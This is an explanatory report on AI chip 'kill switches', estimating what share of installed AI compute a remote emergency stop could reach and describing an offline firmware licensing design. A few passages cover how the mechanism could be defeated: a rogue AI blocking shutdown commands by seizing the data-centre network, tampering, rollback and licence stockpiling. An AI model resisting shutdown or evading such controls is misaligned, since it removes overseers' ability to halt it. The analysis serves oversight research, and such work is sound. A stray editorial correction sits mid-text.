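# How much AI hardware a remote chip shutdown would reach: chips already sold, consumer graphics cards and non-US accelerators

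## What a remote-disable feature is and how coverage is counted

A remote-disable feature is a function in a chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software stored on a device) that lets someone other than the chip's user stop it from working. The usual term in laws and newspapers is "kill switch". Debates about AI safety concern AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Companies train and run the largest models on thousands of accelerators, so an authority that could switch those chips off remotely could halt a dangerous AI system even if the company running it had lost control of it or refused to act. An emergency stop is the use of remote-disable features on many chips at once for this purpose.

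The idea predates the current bills in the US Congress. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) listed "hardware-based remote enforcement" among four ways of enforcing AI rules through hardware, though its co-authors differed widely on which of its proposals were desirable. It focused on hardware because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Its proposals covered only high-end data-centre chips, and it advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

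The chip is one of several places where a shutdown switch could go. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares proposals for AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems that refineries and chemical plants already use. An AI version could block a single network address or cut the power to a whole data centre, and who has technical control depends on the level. A data centre's operator can already shut down its own machines, so a feature inside the chip matters when the operator can't or won't do so.

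### A command or a lapsing licence

In the simpler form of the feature, the chip receives a shutdown command signed with the right cryptographic key, checks the signature and stops. This can work within seconds, but only if the command reaches the chip. An operator can block it by disconnecting the chips from the outside network or filtering the traffic, and so could an AI system that had taken over the data centre's network.

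In the other form, the chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, and the authority stops it by declining to issue the next one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design of this kind by James Petrie, in which small circuits on the chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation. To renew the allowance, the chip generates a fresh random number, the authority signs a licence tied to that number, and the chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its read-only memory. The random number changes each time, so an old licence can't be reused.

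That exchange doesn't need a live connection. A licence is a small file that a technician could carry into the building on a memory stick. A chip with no network connection still uses up its allowance and then stops, so this form, called offline licensing, can reach machines that a command can't.

Licensing delays a shutdown because each chip keeps working until its licence runs out. If licences last 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly across the month, a third of the chips would stop within ten days of the authority ending all renewals, and the last would stop after thirty. If a licence allows a set number of computations instead of days, an idle chip keeps its allowance for as long as it stays idle. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but an outage at the licensing office would then also stop the chips that hospitals, banks and everyone else use.

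### Four conditions for a covered chip

A chip is covered if an emergency stop would stop it. The chip must have a remote-disable feature that is switched on and that nobody has tampered with, and it must be subject to the authority that gives the order or withholds the licence. Coverage is the share of usable AI compute on covered chips.

Most public argument is about whether a chip has the feature, and the other conditions are easy to overlook. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software for data-centre GPUs, cannot disable anything, but it shows how a function can exist without being in use. According to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, a November 2026 report by Tom's Hardware, cloud companies in the region had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, while enrolment outside the partner programme remained voluntary. A remote-disable feature offered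 on the same terms would not cover any machine whose owner declined it.

Tampering is harder to estimate, since the people who do it have every reason to hide it. Chipmakers can make it more difficult. In 2026 AMD announced a line of chips with a silicon shield bonded to the back, which stops the chip from starting up if someone removes it. AMD warns that the chips are not tamper-proof, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. These are not the large accelerators that train AI models, and samples are not due until the second half of 2027. Software can also look for changes after the fact, and Nvidia (2026) lists firmware integrity checks among the functions of Fleet Intelligence. Ansari thinks the sensible standard is evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because absolute protection is out of reach. That may be right for a treaty, where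 inspectors have time to follow up, but in an emergency a chip with a broken switch keeps running even if an inspector later finds the damage.

The authority condition is a matter of law and of who holds the keys. Feldgoise and her... 

*(Correction: please delete the unfinished sentence just above, beginning "Feldgoise and her". The paragraph continues here.)*

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the party able to shut down a technology may be neither its developer nor its owner. A US order binds a US company, but it may have no effect on a chip abroad if another government holds the key for that chip.

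In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 identical chips, 400 have no remote-disable feature, because they are legacy chips (sold before any rule required one) or come from makers that never built one in. Of the other 600, a fifth run with the feature switched off, which leaves 480. Owners have tampered with 5% of those, which leaves 456, and a quarter of these are outside the authority's reach. The authority can therefore shut down 342 of the original 1,000 chips.

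| Condition | Chips lost | Chips left | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 400 | 600 | 60% |
| Switched on | 120 | 480 | 48% |
| Not tampered with | 24 | 456 | 45.6% |
| Subject to the authority | 114 | 342 | 34.2% |

Each step keeps only a share of what the previous step left, so coverage is the product of those shares: 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.342, or about 34%. Perfect enforcement against tampering and switched-off features would raise coverage only to 45%. Coverage cannot exceed 60% unless the feature is put into more chips.

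### Counting compute instead of chips

Chips differ in computing power, so counting them one by one is misleading. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The result for Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

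The share of hardware covered depends on whether we count chips or computing power. If 500 H100s have a remote-disable feature and 500 TPU v7s don't, the feature covers half the chips but only about 30% of the compute (500 of 1,650 H100-equivalents, or H100e).

H100e is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster handles a large model. The sales estimates are also uncertain, and most of their 90% intervals extend from the central figure by a factor of roughly 1.5 in either direction. If the estimate for the uncovered part of the invented fleet were off by up to that factor, coverage could be anywhere from 26% to 44%.

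The number of chips sold also differs from the number in operation. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, some of which are not yet running, and it does not subtract retired ones. It expects retirements to have little effect because recent shipments make up most of the total. Once new chips start to carry the feature, counting those not yet installed makes coverage look too high, while counting scrapped older chips makes it look too low.

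A coverage percentage can obscure the more important figure, which is how much compute remains uncovered. Adding 2,000 covered chips to the invented fleet raises coverage from 34% to 78%, but the same 658 uncovered chips are still running. A dangerous system that needs only 100 chips could still run on those. Uncovered compute can also grow while the percentage stays the same. If coverage holds at 80% while the fleet grows tenfold, the uncovered compute grows tenfold too.

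### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia says its GPUs have no remote-disable feature, which would mean they don't meet the first condition. It said this under pressure from two governments. US lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips in May 2025, and at the end of July China's internet regulator summoned the company over fears that its H20 chip allowed tracking and remote shutdown, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'* reported the claim in China that the remote shutdown technology was already "mature".

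Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* on 5 August. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips* attributes the post to David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. The post states that Nvidia GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Reber argues that chips should not have a built-in switch because it would be a single point of failure and would help hackers, and the same product is also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip from the US National Security Agency with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. He says phone features such as remote wipe are different because the user controls them, and compares a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

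Some of these objections don't apply to the proposals. A feature that a public law requires is not a secret back door, and a rule confined to data-centre accelerators would spare the scanners. The serious objection is that a remote shutdown creates a single point of failure. The risk grows with coverage, because if an authority's key can stop 90% of the world's AI compute, a thief who steals the key can stop it too. Offline licensing would still be risky, but in a different way. A thief with the licensing key could keep chips running, and the loss of the licensing office would stop them all.

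Nvidia repeated the denial in December 2025, when it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence. It described the tool as optional, read-only and unable to modify a GPU. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*, reproduced a more specific statement Nvidia gave to Reuters, which said that no feature lets "Nvidia or a remote actor" disable the GPU. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that Nvidia might see a chip in a forbidden country and still be unable to turn it off.

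All of this comes from Nvidia, which had sales at stake. The August post appeared in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Outsiders would struggle to prove that a chip with 80 billion transistors contains no hidden function. Even so, the prudent count of covered Nvidia GPUs is zero, because an authority cannot plan around a secret switch that the maker denies exists. The denial also leaves open whether a later firmware update could add such a feature.

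Nvidia's announcements since then have not changed that count. In September 2026 it introduced Sentry, which stops a misbehaving AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) but leaves the chip running. *Nvidia Introduces “Killswitch” to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (Qureshi, 2026) presented it as a kill switch. Sentry works from a separate networking processor (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026), and the operator sets its rules (Hardwareluxx, *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*). The following month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would stop supplying a customer who was building unsafe AI (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*). That would block new deliveries but leave the customer's existing chips working.

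On 30 November Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence. The software then covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The announcement concerned the GPUs' identity and location, with no mention of disabling them.

Nvidia's denials do not apply to AMD's or Google's chips. In *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column from the same month, Sharma warned that the next batch of chips might well have a kill switch, but knew of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling commercial chips over an export violation. Unless a maker confirms that a working feature exists, an authority would have to count its chips as uncovered too.

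## Data-centre chips already sold and how fast they would be replaced

No maker has confirmed that its AI accelerators have a working remote-disable feature, so a law that required one would cover almost none of them at first. Every accelerator sold before the law took effect would stay out of reach unless its maker could add the feature through a firmware update. Coverage would rise as companies bought new chips and scrapped old ones. Sales have grown so fast that new chips could make up most of the world's AI compute within a year, but a great many old chips would keep working for several years after that.

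### The installed base by year of sale

Companies had bought AI chips with a combined capacity of roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). People outside the industry can't see how many of those chips were running, so the article assumes a delay between sale and use. A delay of one quarter would mean that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and a delay of two quarters would mean about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it took only weeks, which supports the higher figure. However, Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, some time before a data centre receives the machine, which would make the delay longer. For comparison, OpenAI used a total of about 1.7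 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The first column below adds up, by year, the sales by chip and quarter that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Amazon then disclosed that it had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million. The second column corrects for this, counting each Trainium2 as about two-thirds of an H100. The second column's figure for the last quarter of 2025 comes from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic of shipments by maker.

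| Period of sale | January 2026 table (million H100e) | With the Amazon correction (million H100e) | Share of corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.4% |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 5.31 | 5.17 | 25.2% |
| January–September 2025 | 9.66 | 9.22 | 45.0% |
| October–December 2025 | incomplete | 4.52 | 22.1% |
| Total | 16.54 (to September) | 20.48 | 100% |

The corrected column reaches 16.0 million H100e in September 2025 and 20.5 million in December, in line with Epoch AI's rounded totals. Two-thirds of the compute dates from 2025 and less than 8% from 2022 and 2023, so most of the installed base is years away from retirement.

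The total could be off by a few million. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million GPUs of its Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. Using Nvidia's figure would add about 1.2 million H100e. For the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), the model gives 4.3 million GPUs and Nvidia said 4 million, which would subtract about 0.3 million H100e. The database also omits Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

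The total also leaves out chips from before 2022, but they would hardly change it. In an older series that covers only Nvidia, Epoch AI put the total computing power of the company's chips at the end of 2021 at about a twelfth of its level at the end of 2024. Total AI compute has tripled since then.

### Growth since 2022 and in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It fitted a trend to the compute sold in each quarter. The estimate can also describe growth in the accumulated total, because the total grows at the same rate as sales once sales have grown steadily for long enough. If sales growth slows, growth in the total slows later.

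Sales growth has slowed. Nvidia's AI revenue jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then grew about 70% a year. In the corrected table above, the installed base grew 4.3-fold in 2024 and threefold in 2025, though part of the 2024 rise is an artefact because the figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only begin in that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which collects its latest findings, reported in October 2026 that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Both newer estimates are just below the bottom of the January interval, so growth of 3.3 times a year is too high for 2026.

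Google's chips are a useful check on this. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times the roughly 0.8 million that the January table lists for a year earlier. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips rose faster, by 221% in its third financial quarter according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, but that figure includes networking equipment and chips for other customers.

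If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, companies will buy about 34 million H100e that year, bringing the total since 2022 to about 55 million. Multiplying the end-2025 total by 2.6 instead gives 53 million. On either estimate, companies would buy more AI compute in 2026 than in all earlier years combined.

### How coverage rises after a requirement takes effect

A formula shows how quickly new chips would dilute the old ones. Let S be the installed base on the day the requirement takes effect, and let g be the factor by which total AI compute grows each year. After T years the total is S × g^T. If nobody retires a chip, S of that total is legacy compute and the rest, S × (g^T − 1), is new.

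Not all new chips will be covered. Let c be the share of new compute on chips that meet all four conditions for coverage. Covered compute is then c × S × (g^T − 1). Dividing by the total gives

coverage = c × (1 − g^−T).

With growth by a factor of 3.3 per year and full compliance, coverage after one year is 1 − 1/3.3, or about 70%. The table gives results for other values.

| Yearly growth (g) | New compute covered (c) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
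|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 100% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 3.3 | 90% | 63% | 82% | 87% |
| 2.6 | 100% | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 2.6 | 90% | 55% | 77% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 33% | 56% | 70% |

With full compliance, coverage would reach 90% after 1.9 years at a growth factor of 3.3, after 2.4 years at 2.6 and after 5.7 years at 1.5. These times depend on continued chip purchases. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in AI investment is not guaranteed after 2026, when spending on chips and data centres approaches a trillion dollars a year.

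If spending on chips stopped rising, the growth factor would fall from its recent levels to roughly 1.5 within three years. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued, a constant budget would raise sales from 34 million H100e in 2026 to about 45 million in 2027, 58 million in 2028 and 75 million in 2029. The cumulative total would grow 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.5-fold in 2029. If every chip sold from January 2027 were covered, coverage would be 45% at the end of 2027, 65% at the end of 2028 and 76% at the end of 2029.

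However fast the stock of compute grows, coverage cannot exceed the share of new compute that complies. If a tenth of new compute escapes the requirement, coverage levels off near 90%. Even that is optimistic, because in the earlier example of 1,000 chips, only 57% of those with the feature were covered. With c at 57% and a growth factor of 2.6, coverage would be 54% after three years.

These percentages count chips sold, including some not yet installed. With a growth factor of 2.6 and full compliance, coverage of chips sold is 62% after one year. Coverage of operating chips at that point is 51% if installation takes one quarter and 38% if it takes two. The gap between coverage of sold and operating chips shrinks over the years.

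Coverage does not depend on S, the amount of compute in use when the requirement began. At an annual growth factor of 2.6, coverage after two years is 85% whether S was 20 million or 200 million H100e, but the larger S leaves ten times as much legacy compute running.

Non-compliance adds more uncovered compute every year. Suppose a requirement takes effect with 55 million H100e already in use, total compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, and 90% of new compute is covered. After three years, 85% of all compute is covered. The uncovered remainder is the original 55 million H100e plus another 91 million sold since, together about seven times all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The uncovered compute sold after the requirement takes effect exceeds the original 55 million after about two and a half years.

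### How long old chips stay in service

The formula assumes that companies never retire a chip. They do, but estimates of when vary widely, partly because people use the word "life" for different things. A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. Its economic life ends when the owner could earn more by using the electricity and floor space for something else. Its physical life ends when it breaks.

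Most of the public dispute is about accounting. Amazon lengthened its depreciation schedule for servers from three years to four in January 2020 (SiliconANGLE, *Resetting GPU depreciation*, 2025). According to DSHR's Blog (2025), Amazon and Oracle moved from five years to six in 2024, and Meta moved from five to five and a half in January 2025. Amazon then returned to five years for some equipment and expected the change to cut its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1%.

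These choices matter to investors because a longer depreciation schedule makes each year's profit look better. Depreciating a $25,000 H100 over three years takes about $8,300 a year off profits, compared with about $4,200 over six. The short-seller Jim Chanos argued in July 2025 that if Meta's AI chips have an economic life of two to three years, most of the company's profits are materially overstated. DSHR's Blog also cites a Barclays estimate that higher depreciation would take 5–10% off earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Managers therefore have a reason to favour long lives, while short-sellers have a reason to argue for short ones. The schedule is weak evidence about coverage in any case, because a chip with a book value of zero can still run AI models.

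How long a chip is worth running depends on what new chips offer. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. Electricity may be the stronger reason to replace a chip that its owner has already paid for. Based on the power ratings in Epoch AI's January table, Nvidia's A100, which preceded the H100, needs about 1,270 watts for each H100e of capacity, while the Blackwell-generation B200 needs 475. An operator that cannot get a larger power connection could therefore get about 2.7 times as much computing capacity by replacing A100s with B200s.

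An operator with spare power has less reason to switch off old chips. Epoch AI reported in May that strong demand in 2026 had raised the hourly price of renting a GPU by about 30%, and higher prices keep more old chips profitable to run. *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) cites an analyst who said that older chips remain in good use and do not lose value that fast. Contracts also keep chips in place. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long terms, so the chips it uses stay in its fleet for several years. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the compute in Epoch AI's data, so their policies strongly affect how fast chips are replaced.

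When one of these companies gets rid of a chip, someone else may buy it. Asked about lifespans, an Nvidia spokesperson pointed to the resale market, where buyers use older chips to run finished models or for general scientific computing. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* says this appears to be the industry's best argument and finds the logic sound in principle. It describes a "value cascade" in which a chip first trains new models, then runs finished ones, and finally does bulk scientific work.

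A strong resale market would help the hyperscalers' accounts but would be bad for coverage, because selling old chips makes the seller's fleet newer without reducing the number of legacy chips in the world. Resale may also make those chips harder to shut down by ordinary means. An authority could telephone a handful of large companies while they still owned the chips, but after resale it might have to find hundreds of smaller buyers, some of them in other countries.

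Chips already sold can stay in use only as long as they physically last, which Epoch AI estimates is typically probably three to six years. In its guide to the sales data, Epoch adds that the exact figures are controversial and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are likely still in service. Breakdowns alone would remove these chips slowly. Assuming 10% failed each year, 73% would still work after three years.

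Older chip generations also appear to have declined slowly. In its older Nvidia series, Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2024 the total computing power of Volta chips, introduced in 2017, had fallen by only about a quarter from its peak. The total for the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, had fallen by about 8% from its peak earlier that year. These are modelled estimates and nobody has counted the machines, so they reflect what Epoch AI considers plausible more than what operators did.

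Research papers offer independent evidence that people still use the A100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2020. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 in AI papers for 2026, about the same as in 2025 and well above the 9,823 for the H100 and H200. Mentions of the A100's predecessor, the V100, fell by 34%. Mentions are weak evidence about the largest fleets, because papers come out months after the experiments and universities tend to keep equipment longer than cloud companies.

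The same index lists 41,208 A100s in identifiable clusters, compared with 460,904 Hopper GPUs, and describes the A100s as a legacy fleet. These counts can't be used to work out how many A100s their owners have scrapped, because the index includes only a small share of either generation. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has sold about 900,000 A100s since the start of 2022, and Nvidia reported selling 4 million Hoppers outside China.

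If all 900,000 of those A100s still worked, they would make up only 1.4% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. That is still about 280,000 H100e, almost as much as Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI in 2026 and one of the larger AI facilities in the world. However, scattered A100s would be much harder to use as a single machine.

The next table applies fixed lifespans to the compute sold by the end of 2025. All of this is legacy compute, whatever a future law requires. The table assumes that owners retire all of each year's purchases at the end of their last year of service.

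| At the end of | Three-year life (million H100e left) | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 2026 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| 2027 | 13.7 | 18.9 | 20.5 |
| 2028 | 0 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0 | 18.9 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real retirements would be more gradual, but because companies bought so much of the stock in 2025, very little of it would be retired until the 2025 chips wear out or become unprofitable to run. Most of it would then be retired within a short time. The roughly 34 million H100e sold in 2026 would follow a year later.

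Retiring old chips makes little difference to the coverage percentage while sales are growing fast. At a growth factor of 2.6 with full compliance, coverage three years after a requirement is 94% if chips last for ever and 96% if they last four years, because the old chips are by then a small part of the total either way. Retirement matters because it eventually reduces the absolute amount of legacy compute to zero, which sales growth cannot do.

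### The cost of delay

Every accelerator sold while a government debates a requirement, or while engineers work on the feature, adds to the legacy stock. At Epoch AI's older growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the 20 million H100e of 2025 would have become about 66 million after one year of delay and 218 million after two. Growth was slower in 2026, and the total at the end of that year is probably about 55 million. If the stock then grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach about 143 million after one more year and 372 million after two. Even at 1.5 times a year, it would reach about 83 million and then 124 million.

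Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a chip company has to design the feature, test it and put it into production. Recent generations of Nvidia and Google chips came about two years apart, which gives a rough idea of the time involved. Nvidia first shipped the H100 in late 2022 and Blackwell in late 2024. Epoch AI's notes on Google's chips date the preview of the TPU v5p to December 2023 and that of the v7, its successor in large-scale training, to November 2025. The gap between generations doesn't show how long design takes, because companies develop several generations at once. If a rule arrives after engineers have settled a design, the feature may therefore have to wait for the next one.

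A new generation of chips also takes time to replace the old one. Blackwell went on sale in the last quarter of 2024, but according to the January table, Hopper chips still supplied 57% of the compute that the two generations added that quarter. Their share was still about 12% over the first nine months of 2025. If only the newest design had a remote-disable feature and older designs stayed on the market, the feature would at first cover well under 100% of new compute. A ban on selling the older designs would solve that but would cause a shortage while factories changed over.

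Suppose a law passes at the start of 2027 and every new chip has a working shutdown feature from the start of 2029. If the total stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the legacy stock at that point would be about 372 million H100e, less whatever owners had retired. Coverage would pass 85% at the start of 2031. The last legacy chips would leave service at the end of 2032 if chips last four years, or at the end of 2034 if they last six. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year from 2027, the legacy stock would be only a third as large, but coverage at the start of 2031 would be about 56%.

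A deadline could also change what companies buy, because firms that dislike a remote switch would have two years to order chips without one, though limited factory capacity would restrict how many they could get. Chips without the switch might then sell at a premium, which would give their owners a reason to keep them running longer. A government could weaken that incentive by banning large data centres from running them after a set date, but the owners would then have to replace working hardware early, and the cost would grow with every year of sales before the deadline.

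## Two designs: a licence in firmware and a switch built into new chips

The figures so far rest on the assumption that a chip sold without a remote-disable feature never gets one. James Petrie, whose work on chip licensing came up earlier, has published a design for one that the maker might be able to add to some chips through a firmware update. He has also published a design for a switch spread across the silicon itself, which would be much harder to defeat but could go only into chips not yet made.

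### Offline licensing in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of offline licensing Petrie could devise. He designed it mainly for stolen and smuggled chips, but noted that a regulator who learned of a very dangerous AI system could also withhold licences more broadly.

In this design a licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock), the identity number of one chip and a serial number. The owner collects the identity numbers of its chips and applies to the regulator, by email if need be. If the regulator approves, it signs the files with its private key. The chipmaker could deliver them, but Petrie would keep the decision away from the maker, which might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. The firmware on the chip then works as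 follows:

1. When the chip starts up, the firmware looks for a licence in memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than any used before, that the allowance makes sense and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If one passes, the firmware permanently records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and lets the chip run normally.
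4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time the chip spends in use. Because the firmware doesn't need to know what the chip is computing, he thought the change would probably be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

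In the simple version, switching a chip off wastes whatever remains of its licence. Owners could also save up licences and use them to keep running after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. To prevent such stockpiling, Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for attestation, a signed report from the chip about its own state, showing that it has used its earlier licences.

The scheme relies on three security features in the hardware. One is firmware verification, usually called secure boot, which allows the chip to start only with firmware that carries the maker's signature. Without it, an owner could load firmware that had no licence check.

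Rollback protection stops a chip from running older firmware that has a genuine signature but predates the licence check. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up, and it refuses any firmware whose version number is below the counter. Whoever installs the new firmware has to raise the counter, and the regulator needs proof that this happened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, calls rollback protection a critical component of firmware-based rules that change over time.

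The third feature is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner can't easily rewrite. The firmware uses it to record which licences it has already accepted. The memory can also hold the chip's identity number.

The amount of this memory could limit how fast an emergency stop works. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence uses up one bit and the chip has to last five years, 100 spare bits would allow a new licence only about every 18 days, and 50 bits about every 36 days. He suggests tying each licence to a fresh random number, as in the exchange described earlier. That would remove the need for a record of past licences and allow shorter licences, but it would make the system more complicated.

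### The evidence on the H100

Petrie argued that Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary features. He relied on Nvidia's March 2024 product brief for one version, the H100 NVL, which lists secure boot and rollback protection. He inferred that the chip also has secure memory, because rollback protection needs somewhere safe to keep a counter. On that basis, he estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that makers could in the best case deploy it to new and existing chips within a year.

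A product brief is weak evidence for this purpose. Makers designed these features mainly to protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but a licensing scheme has to withstand the owner, who physically has the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) pointed out this difference in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop with hardware-security researchers. They described research on AI chip licensing as being at an early stage and listed whether existing secure boot is adequate among the open questions.

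Past failures of secure boot give some reason for doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists Intel, Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia among the companies that have failed to implement it robustly, and says Nvidia's AI chips use a broader-purpose processor instead of a dedicated hardware security module. Some firmware is also stored in read-only memory, which updates can't change, so a flaw there would last as long as the chip. Even so, the paper says existing mechanisms may prove secure enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also leaves open whether the H100's confidential computing, a related feature that shields code and data from outsiders, is secure enough, and suggests that governments might need new chips.

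A working trial would help settle the matter, but none seems to have taken place in public. In April 2026 Ansari still classed off-switches and remote disablement as plausible ideas without working prototypes. Nvidia's denial in December 2025 implies that it had not shipped licensing firmware by then. The lack of a trial doesn't refute Petrie's one-year estimate, which assumed that a chipmaker would take on the work.

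Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. It shows that licensing hardware after sale is practical. An emergency stop would face more determined resistance than Intel's licences do, because a customer who wants an extra function from Intel can pay for it.

### Updating chips already in service

An update would need cooperation from both the maker and the owner. Secure boot rejects firmware without the maker's signature, so a regulator can't write and distribute its own. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect such updates to need substantial help from chip designers. They add that several manufacturers supply an accelerator's components, so the help might not have to come from the main designer.

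The owner then has to install the update and raise the rollback counter. Few owners would volunteer to install firmware that could shut down their machines. Petrie would prefer the law to require the update. Failing that, he suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment under US export rules when the owner next buys chips.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would be a poor way to deliver a shutdown because it is read-only and runs only where the customer has installed it. It could be more useful for checking that an owner had installed licensing firmware. On Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin, it collects signed measurements from each GPU and compares them with reference values, daily or on demand.

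Hopper GPUs can join Fleet Intelligence but don't get this check, and Nvidia doesn't list the A100 as supported. The limit for Hopper may be in the service rather than the chip, since Ansari cites a RAND report that describes remote attestation on the H100. Only about 100,000 GPUs were in the service in November 2026, equal to about 1.5% of the 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by October 2025.

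The table estimates how much of the installed base an update could reach if Hopper and later Nvidia chips qualified and A100s did not. It compares Epoch AI's estimates of Hopper and Blackwell sales with the corrected total for September 2025, counting each Blackwell GPU as about 2.5 H100e.

| Chips sold by September 2025 | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 | 27% |
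| Nvidia Blackwell | 6.4 | 40% |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Other makers' chips and Nvidia's versions for China | 5.0 | 31% |
| Total | 16.0 | 100% |

The qualifying chips come to about 10.7 million H100e, or 67% of the total. Using Nvidia's own shipment figures instead gives 69%. Leaving out the A100 lowers the share only slightly. Most of the compute that an Nvidia update couldn't reach is in other makers' chips, which would need their own firmware.

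That 67% is a maximum, and it assumes Blackwell kept the H100's security features. If owners installed the update on 80% of the qualifying compute, coverage would be 54%. If a tenth of those installations failed or were defeated by tampering, it would be 48%. If the H100's features were inadequate, so that only Blackwell qualified, the maximum would drop to 40%. Blackwell's share has probably risen since, because by January 2026 its B300 version alone accounted for most of the compute Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

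### Thousands of switches in one chip

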